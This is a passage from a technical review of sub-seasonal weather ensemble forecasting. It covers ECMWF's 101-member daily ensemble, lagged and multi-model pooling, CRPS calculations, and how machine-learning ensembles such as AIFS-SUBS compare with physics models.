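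The move to a daily schedule increased the number of weekly forecast runs more than the larger ensemble did, which only doubled it. Including reforecasts, which stayed at 440 runs a week in 2023, the total number of member-days on the 36 km grid roughly tripled.

The sub-seasonal ensemble now runs ten times as many member-days, but each needs much less computing than a member-day of the medium-range ensemble. By the same rule of thumb, a member-day on the 9 km grid takes about 64 times as much computing as one on the 36 km grid. The 51-member medium-range forecast that starts at midnight uses 5,355 of the 9 km member-days a week, so the whole real-time sub-seasonal ensemble would need about a tenth as much computing as that one daily forecast. The true share is somewhat higher because the ocean model adds a fixed amount of computing.

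ECMWF could instead have split the 707 weekly runs between Mondays and Thursdays, with about 350 members on each day. This would have improved the CRPS on those two days by another 0.7% compared with 101 members, but users would still have had an old forecast on the other five days. Since 101 members already score within 1% of an unlimited ensemble, spreading the runs over the week was probably better for most purposes. The larger twice-weekly ensembles might have been better for a user who cares mainly about very rare events and can wait for a particular day.

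### Upgrades since 2023

ECMWF has upgraded the IFS twice since then and has kept 101 members, the daily schedule and the 36 km grid. The first upgrade, Cycle 49r1, went live on 12 November 2024. In it, ECMWF expanded the reforecasts and replaced its method of representing model uncertainty. The new method varies uncertain elements within the model's simplified formulas, whereas the old one randomly changed the formulas' combined effect.

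*IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts* (Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues, 2024) describes an upgrade that added no ensemble members. The usual scores for weekly averages were very similar to those of the previous version. In the tropics, the spread fell by several per cent, which made the ensemble slightly more reliable, and forecasts of the MJO improved beyond day 15.

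The new method also made tropical cyclones more frequent in the model. Roberts and colleagues expect this to make forecasts worse for weak cyclones, which were already too common, and better for deep ones, which were too rare. An error in the model's cyclone frequency affects raw strike probabilities, like those on the January 2021 maps, regardless of ensemble size.

ECMWF (2026) announced the second upgrade, Cycle 50r1, on 12 May 2026. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes its new model of the ocean and sea ice, two of the slowly changing influences that sub-seasonal forecasts depend on. ECMWF also adjusted its method of representing uncertainty to reduce the spread of surface winds.

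ECMWF may make a similar change to its seasonal system. In slides from 2025, it planned to increase the seasonal ensemble from 51 members once a month to 101 members twice a month, on the same horizontal grid.

### Whether skill has risen

The main sub-seasonal score in ECMWF's yearly forecast evaluation measures how well the IFS predicts week-3 temperature over the northern middle and high latitudes. The score has not changed significantly since 2021, but it leaves out the gains from both the larger ensemble and the daily schedule introduced in 2023 (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). ECMWF calculates it from reforecasts, which still have 11 members, and uses the same number of forecasts per week for every year to keep the series consistent.

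The last marked rise in this score, in 2020–21, came mainly from better starting states. ECMWF had switched from an older reconstruction of past weather to ERA5 for starting its reforecasts. Because real-time forecasts already had good starting states, much of the rise reflected reforecasts moving closer to the quality of real-time forecasts.

Real-time forecast scores include the extra members, but they vary a lot from year to year. ECMWF's 2023 evaluation found a distinct improvement in temperature forecasts for week 2 and only a marginal one for weeks 3 and 4. This evaluation can't be used to judge the new ensemble because, as ECMWF noted in its newsletter, it used results available by September 2023, before the effects of Cycle 48r1 became visible.

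Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2024) cover the first full year after the change in the next edition of *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*. They measured how well the forecasts distinguished unusually warm weeks from others in summer, and unusually cold weeks in winter. The forecasts did less well in summer 2023 than in the exceptional summer of 2022, but about as well as in other recent years. In winter 2023–24, the forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 beat a simple reference, which assumes that the weather predicted for week 2 will persist, by a record margin. The record was due in large part to the reference doing unusually badly that winter, because there were no long spells of blocking, in which a stationary high keeps the weather the same for weeks.

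Haiden and colleagues concluded that the extra members and daily runs had "enhanced the effective value of the forecast". To show the effect of the extra members, they reprinted the scorecard from before the upgrade. Their conclusion is reasonable because theory and the earlier tests support it, but the first year of operational scores adds little evidence.

Later results are similar. In May 2026, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reported signs of improvement in forecasts two weeks ahead and less progress in weeks 3 and 4. By then the 2024 upgrade had also affected the scores, so they cannot show what the larger ensemble contributed.

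ECMWF could measure the effect of the larger ensemble from forecasts it already has, by drawing 51 members at random from each 101-member forecast and scoring both ensembles against the same weather. This would be a better way to look for a 1% gain than comparing one year with another. To measure the effect of the daily schedule, it could compare the score of each day's forecast with that of the latest Monday or Thursday forecast for the same week. A few years of forecasts should be enough to estimate both effects for large regions, though rare events would take much longer.

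## Other centres, lagged ensembles and combined ensembles

ECMWF's *S2S global sub-seasonal to seasonal ensemble real-time forecasts* lists thirteen centres that contribute to the S2S database, with ensembles ranging from 4 members to ECMWF's own 101. Several other centres run far fewer members at a time and pool the runs from successive days. A centre can also pool runs on two different grids or from different models. Pooling existing runs needs hardly any extra computing, but the added members may be less skilful than the newest ones or have different faults, so the 1 + 1/M law alone cannot predict the gain.

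### What other centres run

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has two systems that reach the sub-seasonal range. The National Academies (2016) described the older one, CFSv2, as starting four members four times a day, and ECMWF still lists it with 16 members a day. The other is the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). The upgrade to version 12 in 2020 increased GEFS from 21 members to 31 and refined its grid from about 33 km to 25 km (NOAA, 2020). ExecutiveGov reported that the upgrade would also more than double the forecast length, to 35 days. GEFS was still at version 12 in June 2026, when NOAA issued a bug fix described in the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026).

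The British system, GloSea6, starts only four members a day. The Met Office planned to increase the ensemble size in a second phase, but left it unchanged in the upgrade of March 2026. Australia's ACCESS-S2 starts 33 members a day, and Wedd, Alves and colleagues (2022) describe in *ACCESS-S2* how the Bureau of Meteorology pools three days of them into a 99-member forecast. The bureau's *ACCESS-S climate forecast system* lists ACCESS-S2 as the current version.

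The Japan Meteorological Agency moved its one-month forecasts to a new model, CPS4, on 22 January 2026. According to JMA (2025), these forecasts have 50 members a week, started on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. The archive of IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, holds 21-member forecasts from Canada, started every Monday and Thursday since June 2024.

The last column of the table is calculated from the schedules.

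| System | Members | Starts | Grid | Length (days) | Runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 101 | Daily | 36 km | 46 | 707 |
| Australia, ACCESS-S2 | 33 | Daily | 60 km | 42 | 231 |
| United States, GEFS | 31 | Daily | 25 km | 35 | 217 |
| United States, CFSv2 | 4 | Four times a day | 100 km | 45 | 112 |
| Japan, CPS4 | 50 over two days | Tuesday and Wednesday | 55 km | 34 | 50 |
| Canada, GEPS8 | 21 | Monday and Thursday | — | 39 | 42 |
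| Britain, GloSea6 | 4 | Daily | 50 km | 64 (two members) or 216 (two) | 28 |

According to ECMWF, China's agency contributes four members per start, Korea's eight and Russia's 41. Météo-France cut its reforecasts from 14 perturbed members to nine in October 2020 (IRI, *S2S data download summary*, 2021).

Several centres have used their extra computing power for things other than larger ensembles. An early table of the database, on the University of Reading's *Sub-seasonal to seasonal prediction project (S2S)* page, already lists 33 members per start for Australia, 21 for Canada and four for China. Since then, Australia has gone from two starts a week to seven and moved to a much finer grid, and Canada has gone from one start a week to two.

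By the 1 + 1/M law, reliable ensembles of 4, 21 and 33 members score 25%, 5% and 3% worse than infinitely large ones. Few of these centres seem to have published sub-seasonal tests of the ensemble size at which the gains level off. The Met Office study *A Large Ensemble Seasonal Forecasting System* used 100 reforecast members per season, but for seasonal rather than sub-seasonal forecasts. Its comparison of GloSea6 with GloSea5 showed mostly positive or neutral changes in skill, but these also reflect a new version of the model. The most useful sub-seasonal tests are ECMWF's tests of pooling.

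### How older members can help

A lagged ensemble combines the newest forecast with forecasts started on earlier days. The earlier forecasts used older observations, so they are less accurate on average. But their sampling noise is independent of the newest forecast's, so including them makes the ensemble mean less noisy.

A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Scale the total variance of the weather anomaly to 1, and let v be the part that is unpredictable from the newest start. Each extra day of age reduces the predictable part by δ. If a forecaster pools n daily starts of M members each, the squared error of the ensemble mean exceeds that of an unlimited ensemble from the newest start by about

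v/(nM) + δ(n/3 − 1/2 + 1/(6n))

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the error from using older information, which is zero for a single start. With two starts, the average contains only half of the change that the newest observations made to the forecast. The missing half adds (1/2)² × δ, or δ/4, to the squared error.

The NAO forecasts of Roberts and Vitart provide realistic values for v and δ. Their correlations with left-out members imply that the predictable share of the variance fell from about 14% on day 20 to 7% on day 30, which gives v as about 0.89 and δ as about 0.007. The table shows the calculated skill, measured as the reduction in squared error compared with climatology. An unlimited ensemble would reach a skill of 0.110.

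| Members per start | Skill of the newest start alone | Best number of starts to pool | Skill of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.113 | 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 51 | 0.093 | 3 | 0.100 |
| 101 | 0.101 | 2 | 0.104 |

Pooling forecasts from several start times makes a useless four-member forecast useful, which explains why a centre that runs four members a day depends on it. With 101 members, little noise remains to be removed, so the error added by older forecasts soon outweighs the benefit of including them. Pooling five 101-member forecasts would do worse than using the newest one alone.

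The best window is also longer when forecasts lose skill more slowly. The Met Office pools starts from three weeks into 42 members for its seasonal forecasts. JMA raised its seasonal ensemble from 51 members to 85 in 2026 while still running five a day, so it pools starts from about 17 days instead of about ten.

### Vitart and Takaya's experiments

Before ECMWF moved to daily forecasts, it considered replacing its twice-weekly 51-member ensemble with a smaller daily one. Vitart (2020), in *Lagged ensemble vs burst sampling strategy for initializing sub-seasonal forecasts*, used a large set of daily reforecasts to find the smallest daily ensemble that could match the existing system on Mondays and Thursdays, when its forecasts were new. ("Burst sampling" means starting all the members at once.)

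Beyond week 1, 20 members a day were enough if forecasters pooled three days of them. The simple model is consistent with this result. For the NAO, the calculated skill is 0.091 for three starts of 20 members and 0.093 for one start of 51. The daily system would have needed 140 runs a week instead of 102, but it would have given users an equally good forecast every day. Vitart found that at longer lead times, fewer members a day were enough and it was best to pool more days.

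In the full study, *Lagged ensembles in sub-seasonal predictions* (Vitart and Takaya, 2021), lagged ensembles improved the probability scores in the northern middle and high latitudes after week 2, but only with more than 20 members a day. They helped more in the tropics, where they improved even the week 1 forecasts. Their MJO forecasts were slightly worse than those of the existing system during the first 10 days and no worse after that.

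The best window was two days of starts for week 2 and four days for week 4, counting the latest day. Vitart and colleagues report that including still older forecasts reduced skill, even though it enlarged the ensemble. Vitart and Takaya also simulated lagged ensembles with random numbers instead of a weather model. The results broadly agreed with the forecast experiment, so they suggested such simulations as a way to compare ensemble designs with little computing.

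These windows don't suit every system. *Multiweek tropical cyclone prediction for the Southern Hemisphere in ACCESS-S2* (Camp, 2023) describes earlier work by Gregory and colleagues on tropical cyclone forecasts from ACCESS-S1, the previous Australian system. They found that the best lag was two days for weeks 2 and 3 and five days for week 4. A longer window makes sense for a system with 33 members a day, especially for rare events such as cyclones.

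### Pooling forecasts of 101 members

Since June 2023, users of ECMWF's forecasts have been able to pool 202 members from two successive starts, 303 from three and 404 from four. If the older members were as good as the new ones, the average CRPS would be better than with 101 members by about 0.5% for 202 members and 0.7% for 303 or 404. The actual gains must be smaller, because the older members are less skilful.

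Vitart and colleagues used MJO reforecasts to illustrate the benefit of lagging, which appeared after about 10 days and became substantial in weeks 3 and 4. But each start had only five members, so the experiment is little guide to how much pooling helps a 101-member ensemble. If an unlimited ensemble had a correlation of 0.60 with the observed MJO, and the age of the members is ignored, going from 5 to 20 members would raise the calculated correlation from 0.52 to 0.57, while going from 101 to 404 would raise it by only 0.004.

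The best window is probably also shorter for 101 members than for a smaller ensemble. In the NAO calculation, including only one earlier day was best even at days 20 to 30. The best number of days will differ for weekly averages and other variables, and ECMWF could estimate it from its archive of daily forecasts.

The strongest reason to pool such large ensembles is to forecast rare events. For an event with a 1% probability, going from 101 to 303 members cuts the chance that no member shows it from 36% to 5%, provided that the older members give the event the same probability. By week 4, a forecast two days older will often give nearly the same probability, so a user worried about a flood or a cyclone may benefit considerably from pooling even though the average CRPS hardly changes.

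### Why calibration becomes harder

The members of a lagged ensemble start on different days, so they reach the same calendar week at different lead times. In the third week of a forecast started on a Monday, the members started that day are at days 15 to 21, those started on Sunday are at days 16 to 22, and those started on Saturday are at days 17 to 23. The model's drift depends on the lead time, so a forecaster has to subtract a different model climatology from each group.

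Even after correction for average drift, the older members have a weaker signal and usually more spread than the newer ones. Any weight used to shrink the probabilities towards climatology must therefore suit the particular combination of start dates. Ideally, a forecaster would estimate the weight from reforecasts pooled in the same way as the real-time forecasts, but ECMWF runs reforecasts only on odd-numbered dates, so they never cover three successive days. Pooling the available dates, which are usually two days apart, would make the older members older than those in the real-time ensemble.

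The Bureau of Meteorology designed its reforecasts to address this problem. To measure the skill of its multi-week forecasts, it runs nine members on each of three successive days, twice a month, for every year from 1981 to 2018. The resulting 27-member ensembles have the same mixture of ages as the real-time forecasts. For bias correction, it runs three members on six dates a month. Wedd and colleagues report that the new design needs about 27% less computing than the old one, even though it covers 38 years instead of 23.

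### Mixing two grids

A centre can also divide its computing between a few members on a fine grid and more on a coarse one. ECMWF tested such dual-resolution ensembles for summer 2016, mixing 18 km and 29 km members. A fine-grid member needed about four times as much computing as a coarse-grid one, so 50 fine-grid members needed about as much as 200 coarse-grid ones. Leutbecher and Ben Bouallègue found that, for temperature near the ground in the Northern Hemisphere, 40 of each did significantly better than the other mixtures they tried.

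Ben Bouallègue and colleagues then used adjusted scores to estimate how well every other mixture would perform, based on eight members on each grid. For temperature on day 5, the best mixture using the same amount of computing was 45 fine-grid members and 20 coarse-grid ones. They also removed the limit on computing and considered mixtures of up to 50 fine-grid and 200 coarse-grid members. The best had all 50 fine-grid members but only 25 coarse-grid ones, and adding more coarse-grid members made the score worse.

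The kernel form of the CRPS explains why. Let C₁ and C₂ be the average scores of two ensembles, and λ the total weight given to the first. The combined score is

λC₁ + (1 − λ)C₂ − λ(1 − λ)R

R measures how different the ensembles are. It is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other, minus the average distance between members within the same ensemble. (The average within each ensemble includes the zeros from comparing a member with itself.) The first two terms give the weighted average of the two scores, and the last is the benefit of combining them. If the first ensemble is the better one, giving each ensemble half the weight beats using it alone only if

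C₂ − C₁ < R/2

The best weight for the first ensemble, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues derived, is

λ = (C₂ − C₁ + R)/(2R)

When every member counts equally, adding coarse-grid members raises their total weight, which can pull the forecast towards the poorer model. With the best weights, many different mixtures scored close to the best possible. Weighting did not improve the mixture of 45 and 20, where equal weights already gave a good balance. These results are for uncorrected forecasts compared with weather stations, and correcting each grid's biases might make the coarse-grid members more useful.

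### ECMWF's 152 members

ECMWF's two ensembles that start at midnight, with 51 members on the 9 km grid and 101 on the 36 km grid, together provide 152 members up to day 15. Roberts and colleagues explain in a conference abstract on combining them that the two sets have different biases and represent conditions at a single place differently, so the members are not all equally likely. Forecasters could calibrate one set to the other, or both to observations, but this is a large task with so many members.

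The table shows how much this could matter. Its figures are all calculated, assuming that the fine-grid ensemble is reliable and that extra random errors would make a coarse-grid ensemble of unlimited size score 3% worse.

| Ensemble | CRPS, compared with an unlimited fine-grid ensemble |
|---|---|
| 101 coarse-grid members | 4.0% worse |
| 51 fine-grid members | 2.0% worse |
| All 152, counted equally | 2.0% worse |
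| All 152, with the best weights | 1.3% worse |

Weighting all 152 members equally would bring no benefit over using the 51 fine-grid members alone, because two thirds of the weight would go to the poorer model. The best weighting gives each coarse-grid member about a quarter of the weight of a fine-grid member. If both grids were equally good, all 152 members together would score only 0.7% worse than an infinitely large ensemble.

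How close the real ensembles come to this depends on the forecast. Vitart and colleagues expect the combination to help with events that are not very sensitive to the grid, such as the tracks of tropical cyclones. The combination is less promising for forecasts of wind in a mountain valley. Roberts and colleagues avoid the calibration problem by comparing the ensembles on features far larger than the boxes of either grid. They use surface pressure or the height of a pressure surface to identify areas of cyclonic and anticyclonic weather on scales of 500 to 6,000 km. They planned to score the separate and combined ensembles over a year of forecasts.

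The combination can help sub-seasonal users only at the start of their range, because the fine-grid forecasts end on day 15. In weeks 3 to 6, users who want more members have to add forecasts that started earlier or forecasts from other models.

### Combining different models

A multi-model ensemble pools forecasts from different models, usually from different centres. It can improve on a single model because the added members reduce sampling noise and the models' errors can partly cancel. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, citing work by DelSole and others, similarly distinguish between reducing noise and adding predictable signals that one model may capture and another miss.

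The formula for combined scores can separate the gains by source. Part of R comes from the limited number of members and would disappear in ensembles of unlimited size. The rest comes from real differences between the models' forecasts.

Suppose two models each have 50 members with a spread of 1°C. In each forecast, the centre of each model's distribution is wrong by a random amount, typically 0.5°C. One model alone has an expected CRPS of 0.644°C. The table shows the effect of adding 50 members from the other model, calculated for normal distributions.

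| How the models' errors are related | Gain from more members (°C) | Gain from cancelling errors (°C) | Combined CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.006 | 0 | 0.638 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.621 |
| Independent | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.605 |
| Exactly opposite | 0.006 | 0.063 | 0.575 |

The gain from more members is the same in every row, and doubling the first model's own ensemble would provide it too. The gain can be much larger when the two models' errors partly cancel. Even with unlimited members, the first model would score 0.633°C, which is worse than 100 members from two models whose errors are half shared. Correcting its spread would lower this only to 0.631°C. The example favours pooling because the models are equally good. If the second model were much worse, weighting the two equally could make the combined forecast worse than the first model alone.

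Models from different centres can also share much of their code, and therefore many of their errors. Mladek records that Korea's agency switched to a system based on Britain's GloSea6 in February 2022, and Australia's ACCESS-S2 uses the forecast model of GloSea6's predecessor, GloSea5. Combining the British, Korean and Australian forecasts may therefore reduce sampling noise more than it cancels errors. ECMWF's model is less closely related to these three. Camp reports that Gregory and colleagues predicted tropical cyclones better with ECMWF and ACCESS-S1 together than with either alone. They attributed the improvement to complementary biases in the cyclones' tracks and to the larger ensemble.

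Ensemble sizes also affect how to weight the models. For AI Weather Quest, ECMWF lists the members from seven centres that are available for a Thursday forecast, including some from one or two days earlier.

| Centre | Starts pooled | Members |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 1 | 101 |
| Russia | 1 | 41 |
| United States (CFSv2) | 2 | 32 |
| Korea | 3 | 24 |
| Canada | 1 | 21 |
| Japan | 3 | 15 |
| China | 1 | 4 |

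Together the seven models have 238 members. If every member counts equally, ECMWF's model gets 42% of the weight, which limits how far the other models can offset its errors. If every model counts equally, China's four members get a seventh of the weight and contribute more than half of the sampling noise. The calculated noise is then about the same as in a single ensemble of 104 members. Giving small ensembles less weight can reduce this noise, even if their models are just as good.

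Comparing a combined ensemble with its smaller parts does not show how much of the gain comes from having more members and how much from mixing models. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) describes a NOAA system called HGEFS, which combines the 31 members of GEFS with 31 from a machine-learning version. HGEFS did better than either part on most of the main measures. Under the 1 + 1/M law, doubling a reliable 31-member ensemble would improve the CRPS by about 1.6% even if the new members came from the same model. NOAA could isolate the benefit of combining the two kinds of model by comparing GEFS with a 31-member ensemble that takes 16 members from one and 15 from the other.

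## Machine-learning ensembles and the falling cost of a member

The machine-learning half of NOAA's HGEFS belongs to a new kind of ensemble that takes much less computing to run. AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's first machine-learning model for the sub-seasonal range, produces a 46-day member with about 1/200 of the energy the IFS needs, so 1,000 of its members would take about as much energy as five IFS members. Machine-learning members reduce sampling noise as well as IFS members do, but their value depends on how well the model has learned the range of possible weather. They also lead to comparisons between ensembles of very different sizes, which can make a new model look better than it is.

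### How a trained model generates members

Most of these models are neural networks trained on ERA5. They predict the global weather a few hours or a day ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so its maps become smoother as the lead time grows. To produce a realistic ensemble, developers give the network random numbers and train it to turn them into plausible differences between members.

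AIFS-SUBS gives each member its own random numbers, which enter the network at all 16 of its main processing layers. During training, the network makes four forecasts for each case, and its developers score them with an almost fair version of the CRPS, so the network has to learn a suitable spread as well as an accurate centre. In a related approach, FuXi-S2S applies perturbations learned from historical data to its internal representation of the weather, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

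Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it into a weather map over many passes through the network, so each member takes more computation. *VistaCast* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reduced the refinement to a single pass per forecast day. One network predicts the average outcome for the next day, and a second turns random noise into a departure from that average. A 42-day forecast with three members takes 126 passes through the second network, compared with thousands for a step-by-step model. Hou and Wang could therefore train on full six-week forecasts. AIFS-SUBS was trained on forecasts of up to three days, because its developers found that longer ones did not improve the scores.

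### What a member costs

Schloer and colleagues found that, on ECMWF's supercomputer, AIFS-SUBS produced a forecast about 920 times faster than the IFS and used 200 times less energy. The energy saving is smaller than the speedup because AIFS-SUBS runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which presumably draw more power than the ordinary processors that run the IFS.

The two models also differ in resolution. The IFS has a 36 km grid and 137 vertical levels, while AIFS-SUBS has a grid of about 1 degree, or roughly 100 km, and 18 levels. As a rule of thumb, halving the grid spacing takes eight times as much computation, so running the IFS on the coarser grid would cut its computation by a factor of about 37. Reducing the levels to 18 would cut it by another factor of seven or eight. A physics model that coarse might therefore need about as little computation as AIFS-SUBS. It would probably be less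 accurate, but ECMWF found little sub-seasonal benefit from finer grids in its experiments, so it would be useful to test such a model against AIFS-SUBS.

Training requires additional computing, but the amount does not depend on the number of members. The first training stage for AIFS-SUBS took 16 GPUs about four days. Once a model is trained, reforecasts also take little compute. For each forecast in AI Weather Quest, Schloer and colleagues used 1,000 reforecast runs, with ten members for each of five dates in each of 20 years.

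Machine-learning ensembles were already fast to run in 2021, when *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* reported producing 320 six-week members in three minutes on one GPU, or about half a second each. The model had a 1.4-degree grid and did not forecast rainfall. Its ensemble came mostly from 32 separately trained versions of the network.

### AIFS-SUBS and its ensemble size

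ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that it had begun running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time. ECMWF adapted the model from AIFS ENS, its machine-learning ensemble for the medium range. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the medium-range model produces 51 members out to 15 days, four times a day.

When Schloer and colleagues ran the medium-range model into weeks 3 and 4, it developed strong biases. AIFS-SUBS moves forward in 24-hour steps instead of six-hour ones, so it needs about 40 steps to reach week 6, a quarter as many, and errors have fewer chances to build up. It also has more levels in the stratosphere.

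AIFSgaia, the version trained only on ERA5, has a real-time ensemble of 200 members, according to both the AI Weather Quest questionnaire for ECMWF's *AIFS* team and the paper by Schloer and colleagues. The members start from ten slightly different ERA5 states, so about 20 share each state. Those that share a state are more alike at first than members from different states, but this should matter little by week 3.

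According to ECMWF's announcement, 45 members predicted the breakdown of the polar vortex on 10 November 2026, 17 days ahead. That count means little without the ensemble size, since 45 members would give a 23% chance in an ensemble of 200 and an 88% chance in one of 51.

In their main test, Schloer and colleagues compared ten members from each model using the fair CRPS. The forecasts started on five dates a month in 2007–2011, years they had left out of training. Over the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, AIFS-SUBS was about as skilful as the IFS for most variables from week 3 onwards. In the tropics it did better in weeks 1 and 2, but its forecasts of near-surface temperature were notably worse in weeks 5 and 6. Its forecasts of the MJO's cloud and rain stayed useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS.

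Single cases from these ten-member forecasts are weaker evidence. In forecasts started on 13 January 2009, five of the ten AIFS-SUBS members predicted the breakdown of the polar vortex later that month, and none of the ten IFS members did. But if each IFS member had a 20% chance of predicting the breakdown, all ten would still miss it 11% of the time.

The real-time test in AI Weather Quest covered 29 weeks from August 2025. The ERA5 version's average score across temperature, pressure and rainfall was slightly higher than the IFS's in forecast weeks 3 and 4. The IFS was better for temperature, and the ERA5 version was significantly better for rainfall in week 3. Schloer and colleagues say the IFS ensemble in this comparison had 51 members, but ECMWF lists 101 for its competition entry, the size of its operational ensemble.

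If both systems were equally good and reliable, 200 members would improve the average score by 0.5% against 101 members and by 1.4% against 51. At an underlying skill of 0.05, these differences would raise the skill score by about 0.005 and 0.014. Even the smaller figure matters when one system is only slightly ahead. The actual advantage was probably smaller, because the developers say that AIFSgaia's spread is too small, and extra members help such an ensemble less.

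### Ninety members from four

Fahad and Singh use machine learning to enlarge an existing physics ensemble. They start with FIMr1p1, an American research model whose archive has four members per forecast. Their network takes the mean, spread and two percentiles of those members, along with recent observations of the ocean, soil and atmosphere, and generates 90 versions of weekly rainfall and temperature for each of the next four weeks. They trained it on forecasts from 1999–2019, tuned it on 2020 and tested it on 2021–2025.

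The table shows how much better the generated ensemble's CRPS was than the physics ensemble's. The last row is a calculation that assumes the physics ensemble is reliable.

| Comparison | Precipitation | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 generated members against 4 physics members | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| 90 generated members against 4 physics members | 32.2% | 34.0% |
| 90 against 90, calculated | 16% | 18% |

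The second row combines the effects of a better forecast distribution and a larger sample from it. It shows what a user would gain by switching from the four-member forecast to the generated one, but it overstates how much better the model is. Under the 1 + 1/M law, increasing a reliable physics ensemble from four members to 90 would alone improve its CRPS by 19%.

The first row is not a completely fair comparison either, even though the ensembles are the same size, because with only four members the ordinary CRPS favours the narrower ensemble. Fahad and Singh warn about this and define the fair CRPS, but their tables use the ordinary one. This advantage almost disappears in the calculated row. The true gain at 90 members is probably larger than 16% or 18%, because the physics model is biased and would benefit less from extra members than a reliable model would.

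The generated ensemble is too narrow, with a spread that is 80% of its error for precipitation and 70% for temperature. Another sign is that going from four to 90 generated members reduced the ensemble's own CRPS by only 13% for precipitation and 11% for temperature, when a reliable ensemble's would have fallen by 19%.

Fahad and Singh found that average scores levelled off at 20 to 30 members while the score for the 95th percentile kept improving, but these curves cover only cases in which extreme weather occurred. In such cases, a forecast with a higher 95th percentile will usually score better, even if it would give too many false alarms at other times. A four-member ensemble also tends to put the percentile too low. For a normal distribution, Fahad and Singh's method would place it about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, on average, instead of 1.6. The curves therefore support using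 more members for the tail but don't show that the resulting probabilities are reliable. When Fahad and Singh scored the probability of heavy rain on all dates, skill was close to zero after week 1.

### Checking the rival forecast

Many machine-learning studies compare a new model with "ECMWF", which can mean either the 11-member reforecasts or the 101-member real-time forecasts. The reforecasts are a sensible choice for a test because they cover many more years, but a new ensemble with more than 11 members then has an advantage unless the score is adjusted for ensemble size.

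*Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 members from a diffusion model, TianXing-S2S, with ECMWF's 11-member reforecasts for 2018–2021. TianXing-S2S improved on ECMWF's CRPS by up to 12% beyond day 10. If this is the ordinary CRPS and the reforecasts are reliable, the larger ensemble alone would improve the score by 6.5%. The model's largest improvement would then be about 6% against 51 ECMWF members and 5% against 101, and some of the smaller gains could disappear. The larger ensemble would also reduce the error of the ensemble mean by about 3%.

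Some results for extremes need similar care. For very hot days, the ECMWF reforecasts had a negative Brier skill score after about day 10. A reliable 11-member ensemble scores below zero whenever its underlying skill is less than 0.083, so the negative score does not show that the 101-member forecast would be useless. Ensemble size cannot explain why FuXi-S2S also fell below zero while TianXing-S2S stayed above it, because both had 51 members.

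Mu and colleagues also compared the best member of each ensemble for a 2018 heatwave in the Sichuan Basin. The best of 51 members will usually be closer to the observed weather than the best of 11, even if both ensembles come from the same model. A forecaster could not have known in advance which member would be best.

*S2S-JEPA* (2026) instead compares a single machine-learning forecast with the mean of ECMWF's 101 members on 102 dates from December 2023 to November 2025. ECMWF's mean correlated better with observed temperature in week 3, but the single forecast did as well or better from week 4. This is a demanding test because averaging 101 members removes most of their noise. However, users also need probabilities, which a single forecast doesn't give.

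Biases in the physics-based ensemble also affect the comparison. *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (Weyn, 2024) reported temperature forecasts 4% to 17% better than ECMWF's raw ensemble, but after statistical correction the ECMWF ensemble was about 3% better at four weeks. Fahad and Singh similarly found that they could get an appreciable part of their improvement in temperature by subtracting the physics model's average bias.

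*AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes the model that AIFS-SUBS was developed from, avoids both problems by cutting the IFS reforecasts to the machine-learning model's ensemble size and start dates, and by separating average biases from anomalies. The machine-learning model had smaller biases in places, but the two models had very similar skill for anomalies at longer lead times.

The table shows how much ensemble size alone would improve the expected score in several comparisons. The figures are calculated for reliable ensembles and use the ordinary score unless otherwise noted.

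| Comparison | Members | Advantage from ensemble size |
|---|---|---|
| Fahad and Singh, full ensemble | 90 against 4 | 19% |
| Mu and colleagues | 51 against 11 | 6.5% |
| Schloer and colleagues, real time | 200 against 101 | 0.5% |
| Schloer and colleagues, reforecasts | 10 against 10, fair score | None |

### Hundreds or thousands of members

*Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh et al., 2024) describes ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members as infeasible with physics models. Mahesh and colleagues used machine learning to generate 7,424 members for each day of summer 2023. Those forecasts ended after 15 days, where the sub-seasonal range becomes difficult.

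Schloer and colleagues suggest real-time sub-seasonal ensembles of about 1,000 members. The table shows the effect of an ensemble that size if AIFS-SUBS were reliable and its members independent. All the figures are calculated, and the last column uses the measured energy ratio.

| Members | CRPS, compared with unlimited | Standard error for a 2% event (points) | No member has a 1% event | Energy, in IFS runs |
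|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.0% worse | 1.4 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.5% worse | 1.0 | 13% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% worse | 0.4 | under 0.01% | 5 |

The benefit would be almost entirely in the tails of the forecast distribution. With a large ensemble, forecasters can count rare outcomes directly instead of fitting a curve to a few dozen members. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) compares the two approaches using a 7,424-member machine-learning ensemble. Across 30% of the world's land, this ensemble produced heat extremes beyond those extrapolated from smaller physics-based ensembles.

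This could mean that the fitted curves miss part of the true tail, or that the neural network has a different tail from the physics model, perhaps a wrong one. Members hotter than anything observed are not enough to show which explanation is right. Fitting the same curves to small samples of the 7,424 members would help show whether the curves also miss the extremes of the full ensemble.

### Errors in the learned distribution

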